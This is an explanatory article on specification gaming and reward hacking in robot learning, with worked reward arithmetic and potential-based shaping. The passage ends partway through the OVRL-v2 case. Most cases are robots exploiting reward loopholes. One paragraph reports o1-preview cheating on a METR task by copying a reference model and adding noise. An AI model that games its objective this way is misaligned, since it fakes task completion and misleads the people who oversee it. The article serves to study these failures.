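# Specification gaming in robotics: robots that spin in place, circle the goal or flip the block, and what these cases have in common

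## What specification gaming is and how a robot is given a task

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In their opening example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It flipped the red block over instead, because the reward depended on the height of that block's underside. Similarly, a wheeled robot that was penalised for distance moved but not for turning might, in principle, turn on the spot and never set off for its goal.

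Engineers give a learning robot its task by writing a rule that scores movements, rather than programming the movements themselves. A learning algorithm then searches for movements that score well.

### One wheeled robot, from state to return

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive across a room to a charging dock. In reinforcement learning, time is divided into steps, perhaps ten a second. At each step the robot is in some state, which here consists of its position, its heading, and the distance and direction of the dock. It then takes an action, such as driving forward or turning left. The rule that picks an action for each state is called the policy. After every action, a reward function, usually a few lines of code, computes a number called the reward.

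The algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for less. Written out, the return that Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, use for their robots is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

up to the last step of the run, where r₀ is the reward at the current step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.61, and one that lies 200 steps ahead for about 0.13. So a quick trip to the dock beats a slow one, even if the reward function contains no term for speed.

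An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the robot reaches the dock or a time limit runs out, and perhaps also when the robot hits something. For simulated walking robots, the default limit is 1,000 steps in two common simulators, PyBullet and MuJoCo, according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020). The limit can change which behaviour brings the most reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged hopper whose policy took the remaining time into account. With a limit of 300 steps, it learned to jump forward just before the end, which gained it extra distance because a bad landing would have come after the episode was over. The same paper warns against the common mistake of letting the algorithm treat a time-out as if the task itself had ended and no further reward were possible. It recommends still adding an estimate of future reward at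 the cut-off.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, trained controllers for tiny magnetically steered robots in simulated blood vessels. Their simulator produced roughly 190,000 steps of experience per second, or over a hundred million in ten minutes. Training on that many steps has a fair chance of finding any easy way to score that the designer overlooked.

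Some of the older robot cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of designs or controllers, score each one with a fitness function, and build the next generation from altered copies of the best. A fitness function usually gives one score for a whole run, whereas a reward function gives one at every step.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious reward for the wheeled robot is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. This reward is called sparse because the robot receives it only when it completes the task or, in versions with a penalty, when it fails. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a similar reward that gives the same negative value, say −1, at every step until the episode ends. This version favors short trips but gives the robot no more guidance along the way, since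 every step short of the dock earns the same reward.

A penalty of 1 per step can also make crashing score better than docking. Suppose the dock is 100 steps away, a wall is 10 steps away, and a collision ends the episode with no extra penalty. Without discounting, the robot loses 100 points by going to the dock and 10 by hitting the wall. Designers therefore tend to add a penalty for collisions, which gives the reward a second term.

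The bigger problem with sparse rewards is that an untrained policy almost never earns one. It moves the robot more or less at random, so the robot seldom finds the dock and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the end of an episode (goal or collision), training rarely settled reliably within 500 rounds of updates. The resulting controller was usable only on the smallest open map and got much worse as the map grew.

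So designers turn to dense rewards, which give feedback at every step. For a robot with a destination, the natural choice is to base the reward on either its distance from the target or the change in that distance. Sun and colleagues compare the two with an example. If the reward is minus the distance, a robot at distance 10 receives −10 whether it has just come from 12 or from 8. If the reward is the reduction in distance, moving from 12 to 10 earns 2 and moving from 8 to 10 loses 2. In their experiments, the second kind of reward led to faster learning. Adding either kind to help the algorithm learn is called reward shaping.

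Real reward functions mix these ingredients, and their constants matter a good deal. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) splits the controller into one part that picks intermediate goals and another that drives to them. The driving part receives 100 for arriving and −500 for a collision. It also receives 20 times the distance gained for each step that brings it closer, and −8 for each step that takes it further away, regardless of the step's length.

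*From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), on robots that navigate streets and walkways, sets a reward of 2,000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision, both of which end the episode. The robot also receives 1 − tanh(d/σ) at every step, where d is the distance to the goal and σ sets the scale. At distance 1, with the coarser of the paper's two scales (σ = 10), this is about 0.90 per step. A robot could in principle loiter there and collect this reward, but it would need more than 2,200 steps to match the 2,000 for arriving, leaving out the discount and the other terms. If the arrival bonus were 200, loitering would earn more reward after 223 steps. By this arithmetic, whether the robot should finish its trip depends on the size of the arrival bonus and on the time limit.

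Some designers do without a distance reward. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) concerns a vehicle whose front and rear wheels both steer. Such a vehicle often has to move away from its goal before it can line up with it, as a driver does when parking, and a distance reward penalises that manoeuvre. The paper instead uses a reward of −1 per step and 1 at the goal, plus penalties of 10 for coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle and 100 for leaving the permitted area. To make this learnable, it relies on hindsight experience replay, which goes back over failed episodes and treats some place the robot did reach as if it had been the goal, so that the algorithm has some successes to learn from.

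Engineers want most robots to reach a goal and also to move smoothly, use little energy and stay a safe distance from walls, so they add a term to the reward for each. Freitag and colleagues write this combined reward as a weighted average of a task reward and an auxiliary reward for the other requirements. They note that a robot can score well on one part alone, for example by standing still to save energy.

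### Where gaming ends and other failures begin

Freitag and colleagues describe behavior like the robot's standing still as reward hacking, a term that normally means specification gaming by a reinforcement learning agent. Whether the robot is gaming its reward depends on the numbers. If reaching the dock earns 10, the trip takes 50 steps, and the energy penalty is 0.1 per step, driving there yields 5 and standing still yields 0. A robot that stands still anyway has a sound reward function, but its algorithm failed to find the better policy. If the penalty is 0.3 per step, driving yields −5, standing still is the best policy available, and the fault lies in the reward.

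Freitag and colleagues' results seem to contain both situations. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, with a quarter of the weight on auxiliary terms, standard algorithms succeeded 62.1 percent of the time. When the researchers trained on the task reward alone first and added the other terms later, success rose to 97.6 percent and the average full reward rose from 0.282 to 0.349. Doing the task would have earned more of the full reward from the start, so the earlier shortfall was mostly a failure to learn. In some other environments the new method lowered the full reward. The paper attributes this mostly to agents that exploit the auxiliary terms without learning the task, which is much closer to gaming.

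Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who started the main public list of cases in 2018, set a similar condition for entries. She admitted that the category is somewhat vague, but asked for behaviours that are clearly hacks, not just poor solutions. A robot stuck in a corner of a maze doesn't qualify, because it scores badly by any measure.

The line between specification gaming and a good unexpected solution is also unclear. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and helped it win a game against Lee Sedol. Both came from the same kind of search, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. For someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm, they consider an exploited loophole a good sign. The fault lies in the task specification,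 a term they use broadly to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function. A stronger algorithm may also find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a specification that worked with one algorithm can fail with a better one.

Reward tampering is a different problem from specification gaming. The wheeled robot would be tampering if it overwrote the program that computes its reward, or fed that program false position readings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and explicitly exclude the gaming of a reward function. They judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. The two terms are not always kept separate, and the DeepMind post counts avoiding tampering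 among the challenges in solving specification gaming. The distinction is still useful for robots because an agent that flips a block leaves the reward function as the designer wrote it.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from specification gaming just by watching the agent. The reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that coincided with it during training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. An expert agent in the same environment always took the right order, and the learner came to follow it. After training, the researchers swapped the expert for one that took the wrong order, and the learner kept following even as its reward turned negative. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the research paper behind the post, classes this as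 a failure of robustness in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Once conditions change, the score distinguishes the two problems, because a gaming agent does well on the written reward, while the sphere-follower was losing reward.

### The quarrel over "reward hacking"

The term "reward hacking" has recently broadened, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people now use it for two things. One is exploiting a faulty training reward, as with the Lego block. The other, which the post calls task gaming, is cheating at a task given to a model in words. For example, when researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's language model o1-preview to speed up a fine-tuning script, it ended up copying the reference model and adding random noise to imitate the result of training.

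METR noted in a footnote, quoted in a comment under the post, that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR took the cheating as evidence of habits that training had rewarded. The post's author thinks that goes too far, since a model could have picked up the habit in other ways, even from training with a sound reward, and recommends keeping the term "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward. This narrower sense is the natural one for robots, because in nearly all the documented cases an algorithm optimised the same score that the robot exploited.

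### Krakovna's list

Before 2018, examples of specification gaming were scattered across several collections. The writer Gwern Branwen kept one, as did the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered anecdotes from experiments in artificial evolution. Krakovna merged these into a public spreadsheet in April 2018, starting with 30 examples. Each row contains a short title for the case, a description of a sentence or two, the authors, and the original source with a link. Other columns are for a video or image and for the person or earlier list that supplied the case.

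Anyone can propose a case through an online form. Krakovna checks whether it fits the definition and sometimes shortens or clarifies the summary, so the original paper, where there is one, is better evidence than the list entry. A note under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, mentions a number of new submissions after a burst of public attention, and the DeepMind post put the total at around 60 by April 2020. Only some of the entries involve robots. Many others come from video games, and stranger ones include evolved circuits and a program-repair tool that deleted the file holding the correct answers. The list also includes the o1-preview case, so it now covers both of the things that the LessWrong post proposes separating.

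## The robot that turns on the spot instead of travelling

The clearest documented case of an agent that turns without ever setting off is a simulation in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023). The agent has to reach a goal square on a 5 by 5 grid. It knows its own coordinates, those of the goal, and which way it is facing. It can only move one square forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. An episode ends when it reaches the goal or uses up a maximum number of steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step forward, and 0 for a turn. After training, it only turns and never reaches the goal.

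The researchers deliberately used a faulty reward to test whether human feedback, which they simulated, would correct the agent, and it did. The case therefore shows that a standard learning algorithm will find this loophole if it exists, but not how often engineers leave one open by accident. There does not seem to be any first-hand report of a robot, either physical or in a realistic physics simulation, that spun because its reward penalised distance moved.

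### What the trip costs

Suppose the agent starts in one corner of the grid, facing along an edge, and the goal is in the opposite corner. The agent has to take four steps forward, turn clockwise once, and take four more steps. If the last step earns both the −1 for moving and the 1 for arriving, the trip returns −8 + 1 = −7, while turning until time runs out returns 0. If the 1 replaces the last −1, the trip returns −6, which is still worse than turning.

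Even if the goal is on the next square, straight ahead, the agent gets −1 + 1 = 0 for going there, the same as for turning. So on this assumption, travelling is never better than turning, wherever the agent starts.

Ordinary trial and error is enough to leave the agent turning on the spot. Gajcin and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return after each action. Apart from some random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Early in training it wanders, and each step forward brings a penalty of 1, so the estimate for moving forward falls. The estimate for turning settles near zero. Once turning has the higher estimate in every square, the agent does nothing else except when it explores.

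Gajcin and colleagues describe the fault as a missing penalty for turns, but the size of the goal reward matters just as much. The penalties on this trip total 8, so the agent should travel if the goal reward is more than 8, even though turning is still free. If a robot loses c for every metre it drives and gets a bonus B for arriving, a trip is only worth making when the goal is less than B/c metres away. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 1 per metre, the robot should drive to a dock 6 metres away and ignore one 15 metres away, so a designer who tested this reward only in a small room would not see the problem.

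The other remedy is to penalise turns as well. With −1 per turn and a limit of 100 steps, the trip returns −8 and turning returns −100. Every action now carries the same penalty, so the reward in effect penalises time, and the agent can't avoid the penalty by staying put. The trip takes nine actions, so travelling is the better choice under any limit of nine steps or more.

Leaving an action unpenalized doesn't always have such drastic effects. In another of Gajcin and colleagues' experiments, an agent drives along a simulated highway, and the reward omits a penalty for changing lanes. The agent changes lanes more often than one trained with the penalty, but it still drives, because driving earns reward. In the grid, the useful action loses more reward than it earns, and the agent can avoid it only by turning.

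### Distance moved and distance remaining

The previous section described two rewards, the negative of a robot's distance from its target and the reduction in that distance at each step. Below is the total undiscounted reward for the same trip under each, with distance measured as the number of squares left to cross.

| Reward | Travelling to the goal | Turning for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, −1 per step forward, turns free | −7 | 0 |
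| The same, but with −1 per turn | −8 | −100 |
| Minus the distance remaining after each action | −32 | −800 |
| Reduction in distance | 8 | 0 |

The −32 comes from the distances 7, 6, 5 and 4 on the first leg, another 4 for the turn, and then 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that only turns stays 8 squares away and loses 8 points at every step.

Penalizing a robot for the distance it moves encourages spinning, because the robot can avoid the penalty by staying in place. Penalizing it for its remaining distance to the goal doesn't create this incentive, since the penalty continues until the robot arrives.

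*Tactical Reward Shaping* (2019) used a reward of this second kind for a simulated robot that had to approach an enemy robot. The reward was the negative of the distance between the two robots, divided by a constant. The trained robot found the shortest path to its target, but that path ran close to another enemy robot that could attack it on the way, so the designers had to add a term to account for this danger.

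The progress reward in the last row also favours travelling, but turning earns 0 rather than a negative reward, so a penalty for movement can easily make turning the best choice again. Each step forward earns 1 for progress. If the designer also deducts 1.5 per step to save energy, the eight-step trip returns 8 − 12 = −4, which is less than the 0 for turning.

A small time penalty avoids this. In *Learning to Navigate in Indoor Environments* (2019), the robot's reward at each step is a constant times the reduction in distance, minus a fixed time penalty, except on arrival or collision, which have their own rewards. *RL STaR Platform* (2020) describes a similar reward for a rover, with a fixed penalty per step and another proportional to its turning speed, "to discourage superfluous rotations". Under either reward, a robot that turns on the spot loses a little reward at every step.

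Movement penalties can cause other problems too. The grid agent has no action for standing still, so it can stay in place only by turning, but most robots can stop. If driving is penalized and turning is not, a robot that can stop gets 0 whether it spins or stands still, so the reward favors neither. If the designer then adds a large penalty for turning, standing still becomes the best option. With the progress reward and a penalty of 10 per turn, the trip needs one turn and returns 8 − 10 = −2, while standing still returns 0.

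A time penalty gets the robot moving, but it can also make an early crash the better choice, as in the previous section's example of the dock and the wall. A reward equal to minus the distance remaining has the same weakness. Suppose a hole lies two squares ahead on the route, and falling in ends the episode without a penalty. Falling in then returns −7 − 6 = −13, while completing the trip returns −32. This reward therefore prevents spinning but not ending the episode early. The plain progress reward gives 2 for falling in and 8 for arriving, so it prevents both, though some versions of it reward agents for going round in circles.

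### A robot that only had to keep moving

Spinning can also score well when the robot has no destination. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) wanted a robot to drive around a narrow corridor without hitting the walls. The robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 millimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Its controllers were small neural networks, which an evolutionary algorithm selected by testing them on the physical robot rather than in a simulator. Each of the 80 controllers in a generation drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, and a generation took about 39 minutes.

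The fitness function multiplied three quantities:

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction. Δv is the difference between the two wheel speeds, taking direction into account, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three lie between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight, and the third rewards keeping away from walls.

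Rewarding speed alone isn't enough, because a robot can turn its wheels at full speed without travelling. Suppose each wheel's speed runs from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards), and Δv is scaled to equal 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. A robot driving straight ahead at full speed, with no wall in range, has V = 1 and Δv = 0, so its fitness is 1. A robot spinning on the spot at full speed also has V = 1, since both wheels are turning as fast as they can, but its Δv is 1, so the middle factor reduces its fitness to 0. Without that factor, the spinning robot would score 1 and keep scoring 1, because it never comes near a wall.

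Because of the square root, the function also penalises gentle curves heavily. With wheel speeds of 1 and 0.8, V is 0.9 and Δv is 0.1, which gives a fitness of about 0.62. Without the root, it would be 0.81.

In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano report that they first tried V(1 − i), without the middle factor. This seemed to them the best measure of what they wanted. The robots that evolved drove in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space in the environment, which kept the wheels turning fast and the walls out of range. They called this very smart, but it "was not the behavior that we desired". They tried several variations before arriving at the square root.

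This is specification gaming on a physical robot, though the robots circled instead of spinning on the spot. Under the formula, a tight spin in the open would have scored at least as well as a wide circle. Which of the two evolved presumably depended on which controllers appeared early.

Robots did rotate in place in the 1994 experiment, but because their controllers had not learned anything yet. Floreano and Mondada observed this in the first generations, in most of the controllers that were not among the best. They were already using the full fitness function, which gives a spinning robot almost no score, so the spinning did not exploit a loophole. The best controllers at that stage crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second. The Khepera's top speed was 80, so V was only about 0.025, but that was enough to outscore a robot spinning at full speed. By around the fiftieth generation,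 the best controllers drove smooth laps of the corridor.

In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada again removed the straightness factor. They foresaw that a robot could now do reasonably well just by spinning far from the walls, but theirs evolved to cross the arena in nearly straight lines, turn sharply at the walls, and return to a charging area when its battery was low.

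The battery probably explains the difference. The simulated battery lasted 50 steps, and the robot could recharge it instantly by driving over a black patch in one corner. A life could last up to 150 steps, and the researchers divided the total fitness by 150 however long the robot survived. A robot that spins in the middle of the arena runs out of power after 50 steps, so it can't score more than 50/150, or about 0.33. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest fitness a robot could reach in practice was 0.7. Spinning on the black patch wouldn't help either, since the robot earned no fitness there. The battery and charging area made spinning a poor strategy, even though the fitness function no longer penalized it.

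Later designers faced the same problem with reinforcement learning. *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) compares two rewards for a robot that explores while avoiding obstacles. The first gives a small reward for every step without a collision and a penalty a hundred times as large for a collision. In principle, a robot could earn the full reward by turning on the spot in an open area. The second reward increases with forward speed and decreases with turning speed, so a robot that only turned would lose reward.

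This second reward adds its terms, so the penalty for turning has to outweigh any other reward the robot gets while it turns. The Khepera's fitness function multiplies its terms, and spinning in place makes one of them zero, so the whole score is zero however fast the robot spins.

### An inspection robot that turned until time ran out

Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, trained a controller for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot's inspection task is to find a position from which it can see a given target, without necessarily going up to it. At each step the controller either moves the robot forward by up to 35 centimetres or rotates it by up to 45 degrees. Training took place in simulated buildings, with a limit of 100 steps per episode.

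The researchers noticed that during training the agent often rotated back and forth in place until time ran out. As far as they report, the physical Spot robot never did this, because it received only the finished controller.

A robot may spin in place because the reward makes spinning the best option, or because the algorithm failed to find something better. As with the robot that stood still to save energy, one can distinguish these faults by comparing the return from spinning with the return from completing the task. If spinning has the higher return, the agent is gaming the reward; if it has the lower return, learning has failed.

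For the inspection robot, the reward has these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| End of the episode | 10 for seeing the target, −10 for a collision or a time-out |
| Facing the target | 0.2 × cos θ if the robot faces towards the target, cos θ if it faces away |
| Progress | 2.5 for each metre closer to the best viewing point |
| Time | −0.05 per step |
| Staying put (added later) | −0.5 per step after more than three steps in one small area |

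Here θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the target, so cos θ is 1 when the robot points straight at the target and −1 when it points directly away. On the last step of an episode, the robot receives only the amount in the first row.

According to Kuhlmann and colleagues, the agent was exploiting the reward for facing the target while it stayed where it was. Before the researchers added the last row, a robot that stood still and pointed at the target would have earned 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 per step. Swinging 22.5 degrees to either side would have earned nearly as much, about 0.13. Turning in full circles would have lost reward, because the reward for facing away is negative and five times as strong. In steps of 45 degrees, one full circle loses about 1.9 from the facing term alone.

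Without discounting, the robot would have scored higher by travelling to a viewing position than by idling. Pointing at the target for 99 steps brings in 14.85, which the time-out penalty of 10 reduces to 4.85. Even without the small time penalty, idling returns no more than 9.8. The shortest route to a viewing position was 2.1 metres on average, so a successful robot earns about 5 for progress and 10 for seeing the target, or roughly 15 in total.

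By this test, learning had stalled. The agent was relying on a reward in a way the designers hadn't intended, so "exploits" is a fair word. But it was earning only about a third of what it could have got from the same reward by doing the job properly. DeepMind's definition of specification gaming requires behaviour that satisfies the literal specification, which the agent's behaviour did rather badly.

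The algorithm probably gets stuck there because a half-trained robot is bad at travelling. Say a successful attempt is worth 15 and a collision −10. An agent that crashes in half of its attempts then averages 2.5, less than the 4.85 it gets for staying put. Travelling becomes the better choice only once the agent succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and it won't reach that level if it rarely sets off. The facing reward made idling better than the early, clumsy attempts at travelling, even though idling wasn't the best policy.

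The researchers then added the penalty for staying put. It applies when the robot stays within about 9 centimetres of the same position for more than three steps, and it lowers the return for idling from 4.85 to about −43. They found that the penalty also helped in other situations where the robot had got stuck in one place.

They tested the finished controller on more than 400 episodes in 14 environments not seen in training. With no collisions allowed, it succeeded 81.49 percent of the time. At the same rough values of 15 and −10, a controller with that success rate would earn about 10 per episode even under the old reward, twice as much as the idler. Training had therefore missed a much better policy for the old reward. Changing the reward still fixed the problem, so a designer may have reason to change the reward even when the learning failed.

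The comparison has to use the return that the algorithm maximises, including the discount. For the grid agent with a goal reward of 10 and free turns, the trip returns 2 without discounting and about 1.5 with γ = 0.99, so an agent that turns on the spot has failed to learn. With γ = 0.9, the goal reward is discounted to 4.3, while the step penalties still add up to about 5.5. The trip then returns −1.2, which is less than the 0 from turning on the spot, so turning is the optimal policy.

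## Rewards for progress that pay for going round in circles

A reward for progress goes wrong when it includes a bonus for moving towards the goal but no matching penalty for moving away. The agent can then retreat, approach again and collect the bonus a second time.

### A bicycle that never got to its goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They noted that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

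If the goal is far away, the bicycle gets nearer to it during half of every circle and farther from it during the other half. Suppose a lap consists of ten steps toward the goal, which earn 1 each, and ten steps away from it, which earn 0. The bicycle then earns 10 for every lap until the episode ends, although each lap finishes where it began. If the steps away earn −1 instead, a lap earns 0.

A bicycle needs a wide circle because it can't reverse, but an agent that can step backwards needs hardly any room. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. Arriving earns it 1 for progress plus any arrival bonus. Stepping back and forth instead earns it 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 49.7 with γ = 0.99. So unless the arrival bonus is larger than about 48.7, the agent does better by never arriving. With γ = 0.999, the bonus has to be about ten times as large.

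A penalty for retreating helps only if it is big enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives an example with a row of positions leading to a goal. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The example has no discounting, so an agent that repeats this long enough collects more than the goal is worth.

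The maze robot from the first section had a milder version of the problem. It earned 20 points per unit of distance gained and lost a flat 8 points for a step away. Stepping away and back gains reward if each step covers more than 0.4 units, because the return then earns more than 8 points, but loses reward if the steps are shorter.

### Touching the ball, staying on the line and hitting targets

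This can happen even when the reward isn't based on distance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a soccer robot whose designers gave it an extra reward for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, to touch it as often as possible. The account is brief and second-hand, but the arithmetic is plausible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the failure to the rewards for touching, which add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring. If a goal were worth 100 and a touch 1, a robot that touched the ball five times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds.

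Krakovna's list includes a Lego robot that Peter Vamplew used in 2004 to teach reinforcement learning. It could drive forward, turn left or turn right, and it got reward for staying on a track. Vamplew wanted it to follow the track round its bends, but it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, presumably because each turn also moved it back a little. The robot had no reverse action, so a designer who looked only at the list of actions would probably have thought this impossible. The robot got the same reward for repeating a stretch as for covering new ground, and staying on the track was easier on the straight than on the bend.

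OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

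OpenAI also reports that this score was higher than the agent could have got by completing the course normally. So, unlike the inspection robot's idling, circling was the better policy under the written reward.

A simple repair is to give each bonus only once. If the targets hadn't reappeared, the boat could have hit only three in the lagoon before having to move on. Scoring a run by its highest reward rather than the sum would also make repetition worthless. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. It considers bonuses at every step the more direct problem, because they can favour longer episodes or delaying the end.

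### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without any such side effect. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. For a robot with a destination, this could be minus the distance remaining. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the following to its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

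Their theorem is that the optimal policies with this extra reward are exactly the optimal policies without it, whatever potential the designer picks.

The case without discounting (γ = 1) is the easiest to follow. Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. In a closed loop, s_T and s₀ are the same state, so the total is 0. In Klassen's row of positions, the potential rises by 3 with every position. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2, the same as before the designer added anything.

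With discounting, the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and a single lap no longer comes to exactly 0. The shaping still can't make one policy better than another, because every policy gets the same total from it. Take a robot 50 metres from its dock, with minus the distance as the potential and γ = 0.99. If the robot stands still, it gets 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 at every step, which over an endless run adds up to a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. It also gets 50 if it drives to the dock, where the potential is 0, or if it circles for ever.

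The proof makes the same point one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E( R + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

where R is the ordinary reward, E is the average over the states s′ that may follow, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

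Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E( R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) )

This is the same equation, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that values shift by this amount under any policy, not just an optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

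Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some task, though not necessarily in the task at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change that preserves a given task's optimal policies.

The theorem requires that the potential be a function of the state, that the γ in the shaping term be the one the algorithm uses for the return, and that the potential be 0 wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the last condition includes episodes cut off by a time limit. Designers can easily overlook this condition, and it can affect whether a robot spins.

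### What the theorem does not promise

For the grid agent from the previous section, the trip returns −7 and turning returns 0. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the number of squares remaining, shaping adds 8 to the trip's return, raising it to 1. It adds nothing for turning, which still returns 0, so the shaping seems to stop the spinning.

It did so only because it broke the condition about endings. When time runs out, the turning agent is still 8 squares away and its potential is −8. If the designer sets the final potential to 0, as the theorem requires, the agent receives 8 on its last step. Turning then returns 8 and the trip returns 1, the same gap of 7 as before. The theorem preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, which here is to spin. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this kind of shaping can't create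 an incentive to end in the goal, so that incentive has to come from the original reward. A designer whose original reward is faulty may therefore be better off with a progress reward that breaks the theorem's conditions.

The condition about endings also has a practical drawback. A robot that crashes 40 metres from the dock moves from a potential of −40 to 0, so it receives a single reward of 40 for crashing. This doesn't change which policy is best over the whole episode, but an untrained agent may respond by ending episodes in any way it can.

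The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates include the potential. How much the shaping helps therefore depends on the other starting values. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25 by 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They used the best possible potential, which is the return an optimal policy would get from each state. With all initial estimates at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 0, it found one quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and with 0.01 it did both quickly.

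They also point out that the discount can give the reward for a small step the wrong sign. If a state has a potential of 50 and γ is 0.99, an agent that makes progress still gets a negative shaping reward unless the potential rises by more than about 0.5. If the potential is negative, as when it is minus the distance to the goal, a small retreat can earn a positive reward. These errors cancel over a whole episode, but early in training an agent has only the individual steps to learn from.

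### A navigation agent that kept leaving its goal

Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, ran into the bicycle's problem 25 years later, in a reward where most of the terms were sound. Their agent moves through simulated buildings. It receives a photo and has to find the place where someone took it. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees to either side, or stop, which ends the episode. They took the reward from an earlier method called ZER:

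| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Stopping within 1 metre of the goal | 5 |
| Stopping with the heading at most 25 degrees off | 5 |
| Turning the right way | θ before the step minus θ after it, but only within 1 metre of the goal |
| Progress | distance before the step minus distance after it |
| Time | −0.01 per step |

Here θ is the agent's heading error in radians. The third row is supposed to teach the agent to face the right way once it has arrived.

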